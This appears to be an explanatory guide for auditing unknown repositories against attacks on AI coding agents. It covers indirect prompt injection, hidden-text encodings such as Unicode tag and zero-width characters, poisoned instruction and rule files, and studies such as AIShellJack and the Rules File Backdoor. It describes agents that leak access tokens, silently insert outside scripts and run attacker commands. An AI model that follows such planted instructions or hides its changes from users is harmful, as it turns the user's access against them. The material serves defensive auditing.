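# Unknown repositories as untrusted input for AI coding agents: where payloads hide and how to audit for them

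## Why a repository is untrusted input for a coding agent

A repository is a folder of project files and their change history, which the version-control program Git records. Many public repositories are on GitHub, a hosting site from which anyone can copy ("clone") a project with one command. A coding agent is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a software project. Because an agent that opens a repository may act on what it reads there and may run what it finds, the repository is untrusted input, meaning data from outside a system that a program should check before acting on it. Programmers have long applied the term to web forms and email attachments.

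### From the request to the first command

Suppose a user types "clone this project and tell me what it does" into Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model that controls what the model reads and runs its tool calls. According to Anthropic, a harness provides file access, shell execution, permission checks, memory loading, and the loop that chains actions.

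*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's harness runs the model in a loop. Codex first assembles a list of items: general instructions, tool definitions, a note on permissions, guidance gathered from several sources, the current folder, and last the user's message. The model's context is all the text and images it receives at one time, whoever wrote them. The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something, such as run a shell command. The harness carries out the call and appends the output to the list, and the model reads the longer list. This repeats until the model answers the user.

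For the clone request, the agent's first tool call would run the Git command that downloads the files, and its next would probably open README.md, the project's front-page description. In Bolin's worked example, Codex reads that file through the shell, and the file's text joins the same list as the user's request. Each later turn includes the earlier messages and tool outputs until the harness condenses a long conversation into a shorter one. A stranger's sentence in the README can therefore still be in the context an hour later, when the user has moved on to something else.

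If the README doesn't make clear what the project does, the model may open source files and eventually issue a command to install or run the project. Until then, the agent has only read the repository's files. Executing that command runs a stranger's code on the user's machine.

*Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) identifies three entry points for injected instructions in a repository: documentation, source code, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness loads instruction files automatically as guidance for the model, so their text can arrive before the agent opens any files itself.

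An agent's settings determine whether a person must approve a tool call before it runs. Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how users grew fatigued and stopped reading what they approved. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have instead started with automatic approval, in which a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own product change, and the testers had little to lose in a practice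 environment. Still, the results make it hard to count on users to catch a bad command at the prompt.

### Instruction payloads and execution payloads

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model later reads, to make it act against its user. In a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV ordering the screening model to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

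An instruction payload is hidden or disguised content that does harm only if a model reads and follows it. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found one in an issue (a public bug report or request) filed with Google's gemini-cli project. To a maintainer, the issue looked like an ordinary complaint about API keys. Its raw text also contained a comment, which GitHub doesn't display, telling the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to expose the project's access token.

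An execution payload is repository content that makes the harness, the editor or Git run a program, regardless of what the model decides. The clearest case is a settings file that names a command for the harness to run when a session starts. The command runs even if the model never reads the file, so a model that resisted every instruction payload would still not stop execution payloads.

Malicious code in the project itself is a borderline case. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, includes a plausible-looking package with harmful code in its utility modules, which runs as soon as another program imports them. *LivePI* calls this "code-centric rather than prompt-centric", since a detector that looks for suspicious prompts would find none. But the agent may well be what imports the package, while doing what its user asked.

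In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the user's request affects whether an attack succeeds. They put malicious code into the build or test files of 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. They counted an attack as successful if a planted secret reached a server that stood in for the attacker's.

| What the user asked for | Runs in which the secret leaked |
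|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

In these runs, the model executed the tests because the user wanted them run, so nobody had to persuade it to. Security rules in the agent's guidance made it warn more often but did not clearly reduce the leaks, often because the warning came after the code had already run. For an auditor, such code belongs with the execution payloads, but it differs from the others in that a model that reads the file before running it can still object.

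### The argument for distrust

Strangers can write the content of an unknown repository. The model receives that content in the same stream as the user's request and cannot reliably tell the two apart. Because the agent has access to the user's files, credentials and shell, whoever wrote the content may be able to use them too. The user should therefore treat the content as hostile until someone has checked it. This is a precaution and implies no belief about the author.

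When a user does not know a repository's maintainers, strangers can write its content. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) rank attackers by their means. The weakest can only post issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and code comments, or publish documentation, but that is enough for indirect injection. Strangers have less opportunity to write content in a private project with a handful of known contributors, where outside text comes in mainly through dependencies, the third-party packages that a project installs.

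Harnesses label the text they give the model. In Codex, each item in the initial prompt has a role, and system instructions outrank the user's. But David C argues that models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A database can enforce one with a parameterised query, where the programmer fixes the command in advance and the database engine treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as part of the command. A language model only predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from everything before it. Training it to favour some labels over others makes it more likely to follow the right instructions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

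In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how models internally distinguish roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recover the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. Style outweighed the label when the classifiers were applied to a conversation marked entirely as the user's words. The parts written in the style of a model's private reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

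In the same work, however, plain injected commands mostly failed, succeeding 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one, and only disguised commands succeeded at high rates. Newer models resist injection better. When Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub against five current models, four followed none of them, and the fifth, a small, fast model, followed eight. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. Neither test shows what a patient attacker could do against the model a given user runs, because Nakibly and Babo took only one response per attack and used mock tools, and the commissioned test used browser tools and attacks tuned against an older model.

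A current frontier model will probably ignore a crude injection, even though it cannot reliably tell instructions from data. But nobody can guarantee this the way parameterised queries guarantee protection against SQL injection, and the argument depends only on the lack of such a guarantee. Execution payloads can work even against a model that reliably tells the two apart.

The agent's powers are the most concrete premise and the most open to change, since most users can decide what an agent is able to reach, while few can alter how a model separates instructions from data. On a developer's laptop, an agent may be able to read whatever the developer's account can read, including keys for other services. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's powers in continuous integration (CI), the automated jobs that build and test a project on a server, as an access token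 for the repository, a shell, and the ability to post public comments. David C says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the older security term "confused deputy", which describes a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He endorses the design rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent with no credentials on an isolated machine comes close to meeting this rule, and the case for distrust is much weaker there.

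### Reputable projects and rare attacks

Keeping to well-known projects helps against repositories built as traps, though less than it might seem, since attackers have used fake stars (GitHub's public bookmarks) to make malicious projects look popular. It helps little against outside text, because a project's reputation belongs to its maintainers, and an agent working on the project reads a good deal that they did not write.

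Isbarov and colleagues tested this on live GitHub workflows in which an agent automatically reviews each pull request. An outsider adds an instruction file to a pull request, and the review job checks out the proposed files. The harness then loads the outsider's file as trusted guidance before the review begins, although no maintainer has accepted the change. All four AI providers in the study were vulnerable to at least one high-severity attack in the configurations tested, which covered only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. For Google's workflow, the researchers had also changed the trigger so that pull requests from forks could access its secrets. A developer who asks a local agent to look at an outsider's pull request also puts this kind of text into the agent's context.

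Forks and dependencies give attackers more places to insert malicious content. A fork is a copy of a project under another account, and the account's owner can change any file while keeping the project's familiar name and appearance. Dependencies bring in code from projects the user didn't individually choose. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can also insert malicious content into the original project.

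The other reply is that nearly all repositories are harmless, which is true. Whether a check is worth making then depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Let *p* be the chance that a repository carries a payload that works against the user's agent, *L* the loss if it does, *d* the share of payloads that a check catches, and *c* the cost of the check. The check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

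Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in the READMEs of 4 out of two million popular repositories, or two per million. If, for illustration, every such attack succeeded and caused a million-dollar loss, a perfect README check would be worth two dollars per repository, enough to pay for an automated scan but not an hour of careful reading.

The sum is far too low for some users. The count leaves out source code, instruction files, settings files and anything written in visible text. It also treats victims as random, but attackers choose their targets. More than half of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests addressed a particular agent that the project was known to run. A developer who receives a repository link from a stranger isn't selected at random either. A slower check is easy to justify for that developer, or for anyone whose laptop holds the keys to a company's servers.

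### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

How dangerous a surface is depends on who can write to it and which agent later reads it. Nakibly and Babo draw this contrast for READMEs and issues. The other rows of the table extend it to dependencies and to the surfaces attacked by Isbarov et al. and Zhu et al.

| Surface | Who writes it | Whose agent reads it | Likely victim |
|---|---|---|---|
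| README | The project's maintainers | Visitors' agents | A visitor |
| Issues, pull request descriptions, comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | The maintainers' agents for sorting issues, reviewing code, CI and coding | The project |
| Files in an unmerged pull request, instruction files included | An outside contributor | The agent that reviews the pull request | The project |
| Accepted source code, tests and build files | Maintainers, contributors, or someone who has taken over an account | The agent of anyone who clones the project | Whoever runs the code |
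| Dependencies | The maintainers of other projects | The agent of anyone who installs them | Whoever runs the code |

Cloning a repository copies its files and history but not its issues, which are stored on GitHub's servers. The agent of the visitor who asked what a project does would therefore not have seen the hidden comment in the gemini-cli issue unless it also had a tool for fetching issues. The project's own agent received the comment as part of its normal work. An attack through the README would reach the visitor's agent, but it requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's users or an intruder with a maintainer's access.

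A maintainer can also put hidden instructions for agents in a repository without any obvious malice. The README of LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a machine-learning project, contained hidden text directing any coding agent to carry out a long sequence of downloading, starting a container and training a model "without asking the user for confirmation". The project's maintainers control that file, and they may have meant only to spare users some clicking. The definition of a payload should therefore not require that an intruder planted it.

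Nakibly and Babo count it as an attack because, under their definition, hidden text is an attack if it would make another party's agent act against that party's interests, whoever wrote it. The visitor loses the chance to refuse a large download and a long computation on their own machine, and cannot see in the rendered page that anyone has tried to take that choice away. Some visitors would have agreed to every step, but they could have said so when asked. If someone later slips a bad command into those scripts, the confirmation would have been the visitor's chance to stop it.

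Other text that looks alarming passes the same test. A project that tells its own agent to skip certain issues is configuring its own tool, and an owner who plants a payload to test their own pipeline harms nobody else. The test also suits auditors, who can rarely find out what a maintainer intended but can ask what the text would make the agent do and who would be affected.

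## Text that the agent receives and the reader does not see

An auditor can miss hidden text, which is present in a repository's raw files but does not appear in the usual rendered view. Most READMEs are Markdown files, which are plain text with simple formatting marks. GitHub leaves out some of a Markdown file's contents when it turns the file into a web page, but an agent that opens the file through the shell receives all of it.

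A person can see encoded text, such as a long string of hexadecimal digits (base-16 numerals, 0 to 9 and A to F), but can't read it without decoding it. Other text is readable but sits where few people look. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* gives the example of lock files, long machine-written lists of exact package versions, which programmers rarely review.

An attacker can both hide text and make it easy to overlook. In the README of a project called omron-subnet, Nakibly and Babo found a hidden comment containing a hexadecimal string that decodes to an instruction for language models to buy a particular token. Someone who uncovers the comment still sees only hexadecimal digits. A program can find hidden text by comparing the raw file with the rendered page, but overlooked text is the same in both, so someone has to read it.

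### Comments, styles and white formulas

Markdown files can contain HTML comments, which are text between `<!--` and `-->` that browsers do not display. Nearly all the hidden text for agents that Nakibly and Babo found was in such comments. Comments need no unusual characters, and one more attracts little attention because many projects use them for harmless notes. They are also the easiest hidden text to find, since any plain text editor shows them in full. GitHub does display a comment if it is inside a code block.

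A harness can remove comments before the model reads its input, but a filter that looks only for comments will miss text hidden in other markup. By August 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent was receiving issues without their HTML comments, but Trail of Bits found that text inside some other markup that GitHub doesn't display still reached the model.

CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, can hide an element completely (`display: none`) or shrink its text to nothing. GitHub strips such styling from READMEs, so the text stays visible on github.com. Package registries, where developers download libraries, often show the same README. According to Nakibly and Babo, registries, documentation sites and the preview panes of code editors apply the styling. A developer who reads the README on a registry may therefore miss a sentence that is visible on GitHub.

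GitHub also renders formulas written in LaTeX, a typesetting language with a `\color` command that can make text white and therefore invisible on a white page. The text would presumably be visible in GitHub's dark theme, and a program that doesn't render formulas displays both the text and the command.

### Reordered code

Opening the raw file in an editor exposes all the techniques described so far, but it may not expose tricks that use the characters themselves. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number called a code point, written in the form U+0048 (the letter H). To display a file, a program converts its bytes into code points and draws a shape for each one, except those that only control layout and have no shape of their own.

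Bidirectional controls, for example, are invisible characters that force text to display in a given direction. Unicode has rules for ordering a line that mixes English with right-to-left scripts such as Hebrew and Arabic, and a writer can insert a control where those rules give the wrong result. If a file contains the letters *a b c* between a pair of right-to-left controls, the screen shows *c b a*.

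Spammers had used bidirectional control characters years earlier to disguise the file extensions of email attachments. Boucher and Anderson applied the technique to source code in *Trojan Source*, which they announced on 1 November 2021 in a post of the same name on Light Blue Touchpaper, a Cambridge security blog. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, ignores comments and treats text in quotation marks as data, so it accepts bidirectional controls in both. On screen, however, the controls can make characters appear to move into or out of a comment. A reviewer may see a seemingly active security check that is really inside a comment and never runs, or a seemingly harmless comment containing a word that the computer will execute.

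In a Python demonstration from "Trojan Source: Invisible Vulnerabilities", the code on the screen takes 50 from an account that holds 100, but the program stops before the subtraction and leaves the balance at 100. The paper includes working examples in twelve languages. The Unicode control characters used in the trick survive copying and pasting, so a developer can carry it from a website into a project without noticing.

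Such an attack leaves all the text on the screen but displays some of it in the wrong place. It deceives the human reviewer, whereas a language model, like a compiler, receives the characters in their stored order. For someone supervising an agent, the danger is at the approval prompt. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), which catalogues threats to coding harnesses, warns that a person can approve a command other than the one displayed. The backspace character, U+0008, has a similar effect. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) says it can hide neighbouring characters.

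### Invisible letters

Tag characters can carry a message that a model can read but a person does not see. The Tags block of Unicode has an invisible counterpart for every printable character in ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. Unicode's designers meant these characters to mark the language of a passage, later discouraged that use, and then reused them in flag emoji. According to the emoji standard, as quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, software that doesn't support tags "will display any sequence of tag characters as invisible".

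On 11 January 2024, the researcher Riley Goodside showed that tag characters could carry a prompt injection (Robust Intelligence, 2024). Pasted text containing an invisible instruction made ChatGPT generate an image that was not requested in the visible text. Within days, Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, published a tool that encodes and decodes such text. He suggested that the models' tokenizers could represent tag characters because the training data had contained them.

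Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, used invisible characters to plant instructions in the rule files of coding assistants. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, now has an entry for invisible Unicode under *Obfuscated Files or Information*. One README in Nakibly and Babo's collection contained a request, written in tag characters, that models praise every commit by a named contributor and keep the request confidential.

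The word "Hi" is enough to show how to recover such text. In hexadecimal, the ASCII code of H is 48 and that of i is 69. Each tag character's code point is the ASCII code plus E0000, so the invisible "Hi" consists of U+E0048 and U+E0069. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, takes four bytes for each. Suppose the two characters follow the words "Build notes" on a line of a README:

| What the auditor does | What the auditor finds |
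|---|---|
| Reads the line on a page or in an editor that doesn't mark invisible characters | Build notes |
| Searches for the word "Hi" | No match |
| Counts the bytes in the line | 19, although the visible text needs only 11 |
| Looks at the bytes after "notes" | F3 A0 81 88 F3 A0 81 A9 |
| Searches for the bytes F3 A0 81 | Two matches |

The word search fails because an ordinary "Hi" is stored as the bytes 48 69, which do not occur in the line. To recover the message, a program converts each group of four bytes into its code point and subtracts E0000, which leaves 48 and 69. Someone decoding by hand can subtract hexadecimal 40 from the last byte of any group that begins with F3 A0 81 to get the ASCII code: 88 − 40 = 48, and A9 − 40 = 69. Spaces, digits and most punctuation begin with F3 A0 80, and for those the number to subtract is 80. A search should therefore cover both prefixes.

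With a Unicode inspector, the reader can skip even this arithmetic. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists the characters of a harmless hidden message one per line with their official names, such as "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L", so the reader can spell out the message.

### Zero-width characters and variation selectors

Zero-width characters take up no space on the line. The common ones are the zero-width space (U+200B), the non-joiner (U+200C), the joiner (U+200D) and the no-break space (U+FEFF). *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) explains that two of them can serve as 0 and 1. A long enough run can then spell anything, though it takes far more characters than tags do. At eight binary digits per letter, a twelve-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters. A hex editor, which displays a file as bytes,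 shows a run of the first two as repeated E2 80 8B and E2 80 8C patterns.

A single zero-width character inside a word is also enough to defeat a simple keyword search, because the word looks normal but no longer matches its usual spelling. Nakibly and Babo's detector therefore checks for zero-width characters inside words as well as in runs.

Variation selectors determine how the preceding character appears, such as whether a heart is a plain black symbol or a red emoji. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so a sequence of selectors can encode any data. A single selector after an emoji is normal, but a cluster of them is suspicious.

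Invisible characters can hold program code as well as messages to a model, and such code belongs with the execution payloads. MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers who store code this way and have a script rebuild it at run time. A reviewer would see what looks like an empty string and a short routine that processes it.

### Whether models follow invisible text

A model that receives invisible characters may not be able to interpret them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed instructions written in these characters. Each prompt contained an easy trivia question and hidden text directing the model to give a different answer. Graves varied the encoding (tags or zero-width binary), whether the model could run Python code, and how much the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) revealed about the hidden text.

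With no hint and no Python, the models gave the hidden answer at most 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, the rate was between 0 and 11%, depending on the model and the encoding. Rates became high only with both Python and a hint, and not for every model. Under those conditions, Claude Opus 4 followed text encoded in tag characters every time, while GPT-5.2 followed zero-width text in about 70% of cases but almost never followed tags. With Python, a model could decode the characters in a few lines of code, which is easier than recognising the message directly.

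These results suggest that an invisible message by itself is a weak attack, weaker than the early demonstrations with ChatGPT and Cursor might imply. But a coding agent always has something like the Python tool. An attacker can't put hints in the system prompt through a README, as Graves did directly, but someone who controls a whole repository could explain the encoding in another file that the agent reads. A careful reader could notice that explanation. The percentages are a poor guide to what a current agent would do with a harmful instruction, because the hidden answers in the experiment were harmless and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

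Asking an agent to decode invisible characters gives it both the tool and the hint. It is safer for auditors to decode them with an ordinary script and read the result themselves.

### What platforms and editors show

What a person misses depends on where they look:

| Technique | Page on github.com | Registry, documentation site or editor preview | Raw file in a plain editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | Hidden | Hidden | Visible |
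| CSS hiding | Visible | Hidden if the styling is honoured | Visible |
| White LaTeX | Hidden on a white page | Hidden if formulas are rendered on white | Visible |
| Tags, zero-width characters, variation selectors | Hidden, perhaps with a warning | Hidden | Hidden unless the editor marks them |
| Bidirectional controls | Out of order, with a warning | Out of order | Out of order unless the editor marks them |

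Boucher and Anderson told nineteen software suppliers about their attack before publishing it, and nine committed to a fix. GitHub began warning readers about bidirectional text on 31 October 2021, the day before the announcement, according to its *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021). GitLab and Bitbucket also made the bidirectional control characters visible. The Rust compiler now rejects them, and the C compiler GCC warns about them. The Java team considered them a problem for code editors to handle.

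On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) added a more general warning for files with hidden Unicode text, noting that AI in particular may interpret such files differently from how they look. The warning doesn't decode the text, but it advises the reader to open the file in an editor that highlights hidden characters, such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. That editor has displayed bidirectional controls by default since its October 2021 release, according to *What's new and improved in Visual Studio Code 1.62* (2021). The next release added highlighting for invisible characters and for characters easily confused with others, as described in *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021).

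These Unicode warnings don't cover HTML comments, CSS or white formulas, which consist of ordinary characters. GitHub says both of its warnings apply to a file's contents on github.com. Issues and comments are not files, and an agent that clones the repository never loads the page with the banner. In early 2025, before the newer warning, Karliner found that hidden characters were also invisible to maintainers reviewing pull requests.

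Look-alike characters also make what the reader sees differ from what the computer processes, even though nothing is hidden. The Cyrillic letter Н, for example, looks like a Latin H. Boucher and Anderson could define two functions whose names appeared identical in ten of the twelve programming languages they examined. Two weeks after GitHub's hidden-text warning appeared, the maintainer of curl, a widely used download tool, explained in *detecting malicious unicode* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that the warning had not helped with a case of this kind in curl. GitHub told him the same day that it was working on a fix.

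To reduce false alarms, Visual Studio Code (2022) stopped highlighting invisible and ambiguous characters when the surrounding text is visibly in a non-ASCII script. An invisible character in a Russian or Japanese paragraph may therefore not be highlighted.

The makers of these tools also have to decide which characters count as invisible, because Unicode has no category for them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how all 235 of Unicode's control and format characters appeared in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It kept 130 as invisible and cautioned that other programs might show some of them. The Zed editor's source code, in a copy hosted at git.secluded.site, also lists several blank characters that Unicode classes as letters or symbols, including an empty Braille pattern and fillers for Korean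 script. A scanner that checks only control and format characters would miss these.

### Why a ban on invisible characters fails

Ordinary text needs some invisible characters, so deleting them all would damage it, and rejecting every file that has one would block legitimate files. A family emoji is several emoji linked by zero-width joiners, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. In Persian, the verb *mi-khāham* ("I want") has a zero-width non-joiner after its prefix to stop two letters from connecting, and removing it misspells the word. Arabic and several Indian scripts use zero-width characters too. Nakibly and Babo decoded the invisible characters in two million READMEs by hand and found that almost all were legitimate.

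At Boucher and Anderson's request, GitHub searched more than a billion code changes from 2021 for bidirectional controls that were not properly closed, and 98.8% of the matches were false positives. Many came from real right-to-left text or file paths. The researchers suspected that flawed developer tools had inserted most of the controls, and they expected the number to fall as the tools improved.

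A complete ban can work for bidirectional controls in source code, because a programmer who needs one can usually write it as a visible escape sequence, such as `\u2067`, that the program converts when it runs. Boucher and Anderson think banning the raw characters would be enough for most code, though it would disadvantage people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic. To accommodate these users, they propose rejecting only controls that lack a matching closing character.

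Elsewhere, a check can consider the surrounding text. Tag characters are normal after a black flag emoji but suspicious after an English sentence, and a zero-width joiner has no obvious use between two Latin letters. Graves likewise recommends filtering for the patterns that encodings produce instead of whole groups of characters. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) suggests comparing the raw text with a cleaned copy, raising an alert if cleaning removed invisible characters, and requiring approval if they were near code. This leaves the original intact, so the check doesn't damage a Persian README and a person can inspect whatever it flagged.

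HTML comments are harder to sort this way because harmful and harmless ones look alike. Many projects have issue and pull request templates with comments that guide the writer, such as a reminder to describe the steps that cause a bug. GitHub copies the template into each new item, so the comment appears to come from whoever filed it. Some projects also use comments to pass notes between their own agents. Nakibly and Babo found one platform that strips all comments before its agent reads the text, which stops the attacks but also disables these notes. A project that wants to keep its notes has to judge each comment by its wording and author.

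## Instruction files that agents load automatically

An instruction file gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project, such as how to run its tests or name its files. Because the harness loads the file automatically, an attacker who controls it doesn't have to hide any text or wait for the agent to open the right document. A malicious line is also harder to spot there, because the legitimate lines are instructions to the agent too.

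### Which harness loads which file

Several harnesses started with their own file names. Cursor has `.cursorrules` and the newer `.cursor/rules` folder, GitHub Copilot has `.github/copilot-instructions.md`, and Claude Code has `CLAUDE.md`. `AGENTS.md` is the common alternative. In July, Koch (2026) wrote in *Claude Code doesn't read your AGENTS.md* that Codex, Cursor and Copilot had standardised on it, while Claude Code ignored it. Anthropic changed this on 18 September, and Claude Code now reads `AGENTS.md` in projects that have no `CLAUDE.md`. An auditor who still relies on the July article would skip a file that can now reach the model.

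Harnesses that share a file name can still treat the file differently. Augment Code (2026) compared the vendors' documentation on 8 September and points out that the AGENTS.md specification leaves precedence between files underspecified. Codex reads at most one such file per directory and stops at 32 KiB. Claude Code joins all the `CLAUDE.md` files it finds into one text, at the times that Anthropic documents:

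| File in the repository | When Claude Code loads it |
|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` or `.claude/CLAUDE.md` in the starting folder | At the start of the session |
| `AGENTS.md` in the starting folder | At the start, if the project has no `CLAUDE.md` there or in a folder above |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder | Once the agent reads or edits another file in that subfolder |
| Rules in `.claude/rules/` | At the start, or when the agent works on a matching file if the rule is limited to certain files |
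| A file that a `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` imports | Together with the file that imports it |
| A skill in `.claude/skills/` | When the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant |

An auditor who reads only the `CLAUDE.md` at the top of a project can miss instructions in files deeper in the project, which may enter the context an hour into a session. A `CLAUDE.md` can also import other files. The line `@README` loads the README, and imported files can import others, up to four steps away. An agent normally reads a README only if a task calls for it, but an import makes it an instruction file.

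Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project imports a file from outside the working folder. Anthropic says the dialog is there "to protect you from files other people commit to a shared project". The dialog lists only the outside files, so users get no warning about imported files inside the repository.

Claude Code also removes most HTML comments from a `CLAUDE.md` before loading it. Anthropic says this lets people leave notes for human maintainers without using up context, but it also removes any payloads hidden in them. HTML comments were the hiding place that Nakibly and Babo found most often in READMEs. Comments inside code blocks stay, however, and the model receives every comment if it opens the file with its reading tool.

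Instruction files written for other tools can also affect Claude Code. When a user runs `/init`, the command that drafts a new `CLAUDE.md`, Claude Code reads files such as `.cursorrules` and copies the relevant parts into the draft, according to Anthropic's July 2026 documentation. A malicious line in a file that Claude Code would not normally load could therefore end up in one that it loads every time. The user should read the draft before keeping it.

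### Guidance, documentation and settings

According to the same July documentation, Claude Code delivers `CLAUDE.md` as a user message after the system prompt. A `CLAUDE.md` from an unknown repository therefore arrives in the same role as the user's typed request. The model tries to follow it, though Anthropic does not guarantee strict compliance.

Users can keep personal rules that apply to every project on their machine, and Claude Code loads these before the project's rules. In July, Anthropic wrote that this order gave the project's rules higher priority. According to the current documentation, neither set overrides the other, and the model may follow either one if they conflict. A personal rule against installing unfamiliar packages is worth having, but the model may instead follow a project rule that recommends installing one.

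Instruction files also stay in context longer than documentation does. When the harness condenses a long conversation, it may drop a README's text, but Claude Code rereads the project's main `CLAUDE.md` from disk and puts it back into the context. It also loads the file at the start of every later session.

Settings differ from both because the harness acts on them itself. If a settings rule forbids a command, Claude Code blocks it whatever the model decides, whereas the same rule in `CLAUDE.md` only influences the model. Similarly, the harness runs an attacker's command in a hook at a set moment, but a command in `CLAUDE.md` runs only if the model issues it. Malicious text in an instruction file is therefore an instruction payload, even though the harness loads the file automatically.

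### The Rules File Backdoor

A malicious instruction file can do harm without making the agent run anything. Karliner's invisible instructions in rule files, described earlier, are an example. He published the attack for Pillar Security in March 2025 as "Rules File Backdoor". His rule file for Cursor appeared to contain only harmless advice on writing HTML, but it also had hidden instructions for the model to add a script from an outside server to the pages it wrote. The instructions described the script as a security requirement and included an order not to mention the change.

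Karliner then asked Cursor's agent for a simple HTML page. The agent included the script in the page without mentioning it. Opening the page in a browser would have run whatever code the attacker's server supplied. Pillar demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot in a video.

Karliner reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for the risk, and it kept that position two days later after receiving a fuller demonstration. GitHub received the report on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub introduced its warning for hidden Unicode text, which Karliner credits to Pillar's research.

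GitHub's answer is reasonable if someone reviews the output before it takes effect, because the script was visible in the generated page and a careful reviewer could have removed it. But an agent that writes code and immediately runs it leaves no time for review, and the part of the rule file that caused the problem was hidden from the user.

There is little evidence on how often the attack works. Karliner demonstrates it but gives no success rates. Invisible text was a weak attack in Graves's experiments, but attackers don't need to hide their instructions if nobody reads the file. Pillar offers a scanner for rule files.

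### AIShellJack

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used their AIShellJack framework to test whether a rule file poisoned with plain text can make a coding editor run harmful commands. They took five rule files from a popular collection for Cursor users and paired each with a matching public project. They drew the commands from a library of scripts that security teams use to test their own monitoring. Each script corresponds to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK, and the resulting 314 payloads cover 70 techniques.

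The researchers put a payload into a rule file, and a script then asked the editor to refactor the project according to its rules. Most payloads described an action in neutral technical language and left the editor to work out the command. The researchers removed words such as "steal" from the descriptions because those words could have triggered a refusal.

The editors were mid-2025 versions of Cursor and of Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot, both set to run commands without user approval. Each test ran once, for up to three minutes. An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the payload's purpose, even if it didn't complete the intended action. The researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the automatic scoring 99.1% accurate. In 89.6% of successful attacks, the editor completed the action.

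Cursor's Auto mode, which chooses the model itself, ran the harmful commands in 66.9% to 84.1% of tests, depending on the project. Liu and colleagues compared the editors and models on one TypeScript project:

| Editor and model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Cursor, Auto mode | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% (73.9% in another table of the paper) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
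| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Both models followed the payloads less often in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness matters as well as the model. Success rates also varied with the attack's goal. In Auto mode, across the five projects, attacks that only gathered information about the machine succeeded 91.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for those that targeted credentials and 55.6% for those that tried to send data out.

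The payload's wording affected success much more than the user's did. In a smaller test of 20 payloads, between 15 and 19 succeeded with each of five user requests, some of which did not mention the rule file. At most one succeeded without the surrounding text that gave the action priority over other work. Auditors can look for such text, since few projects have a reason to demand an unrelated command before any other work.

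The researchers switched off approval prompts to test at large scale, so the rates don't apply directly to someone who checks each command. But checking commands addresses only part of the danger, because the agent can also write harmful code into a source file, which the developer may then run as part of normal work. In a variant on one Python project, the payloads contained instructions to add such code, and the resulting file contained it in 277 of 314 tests.

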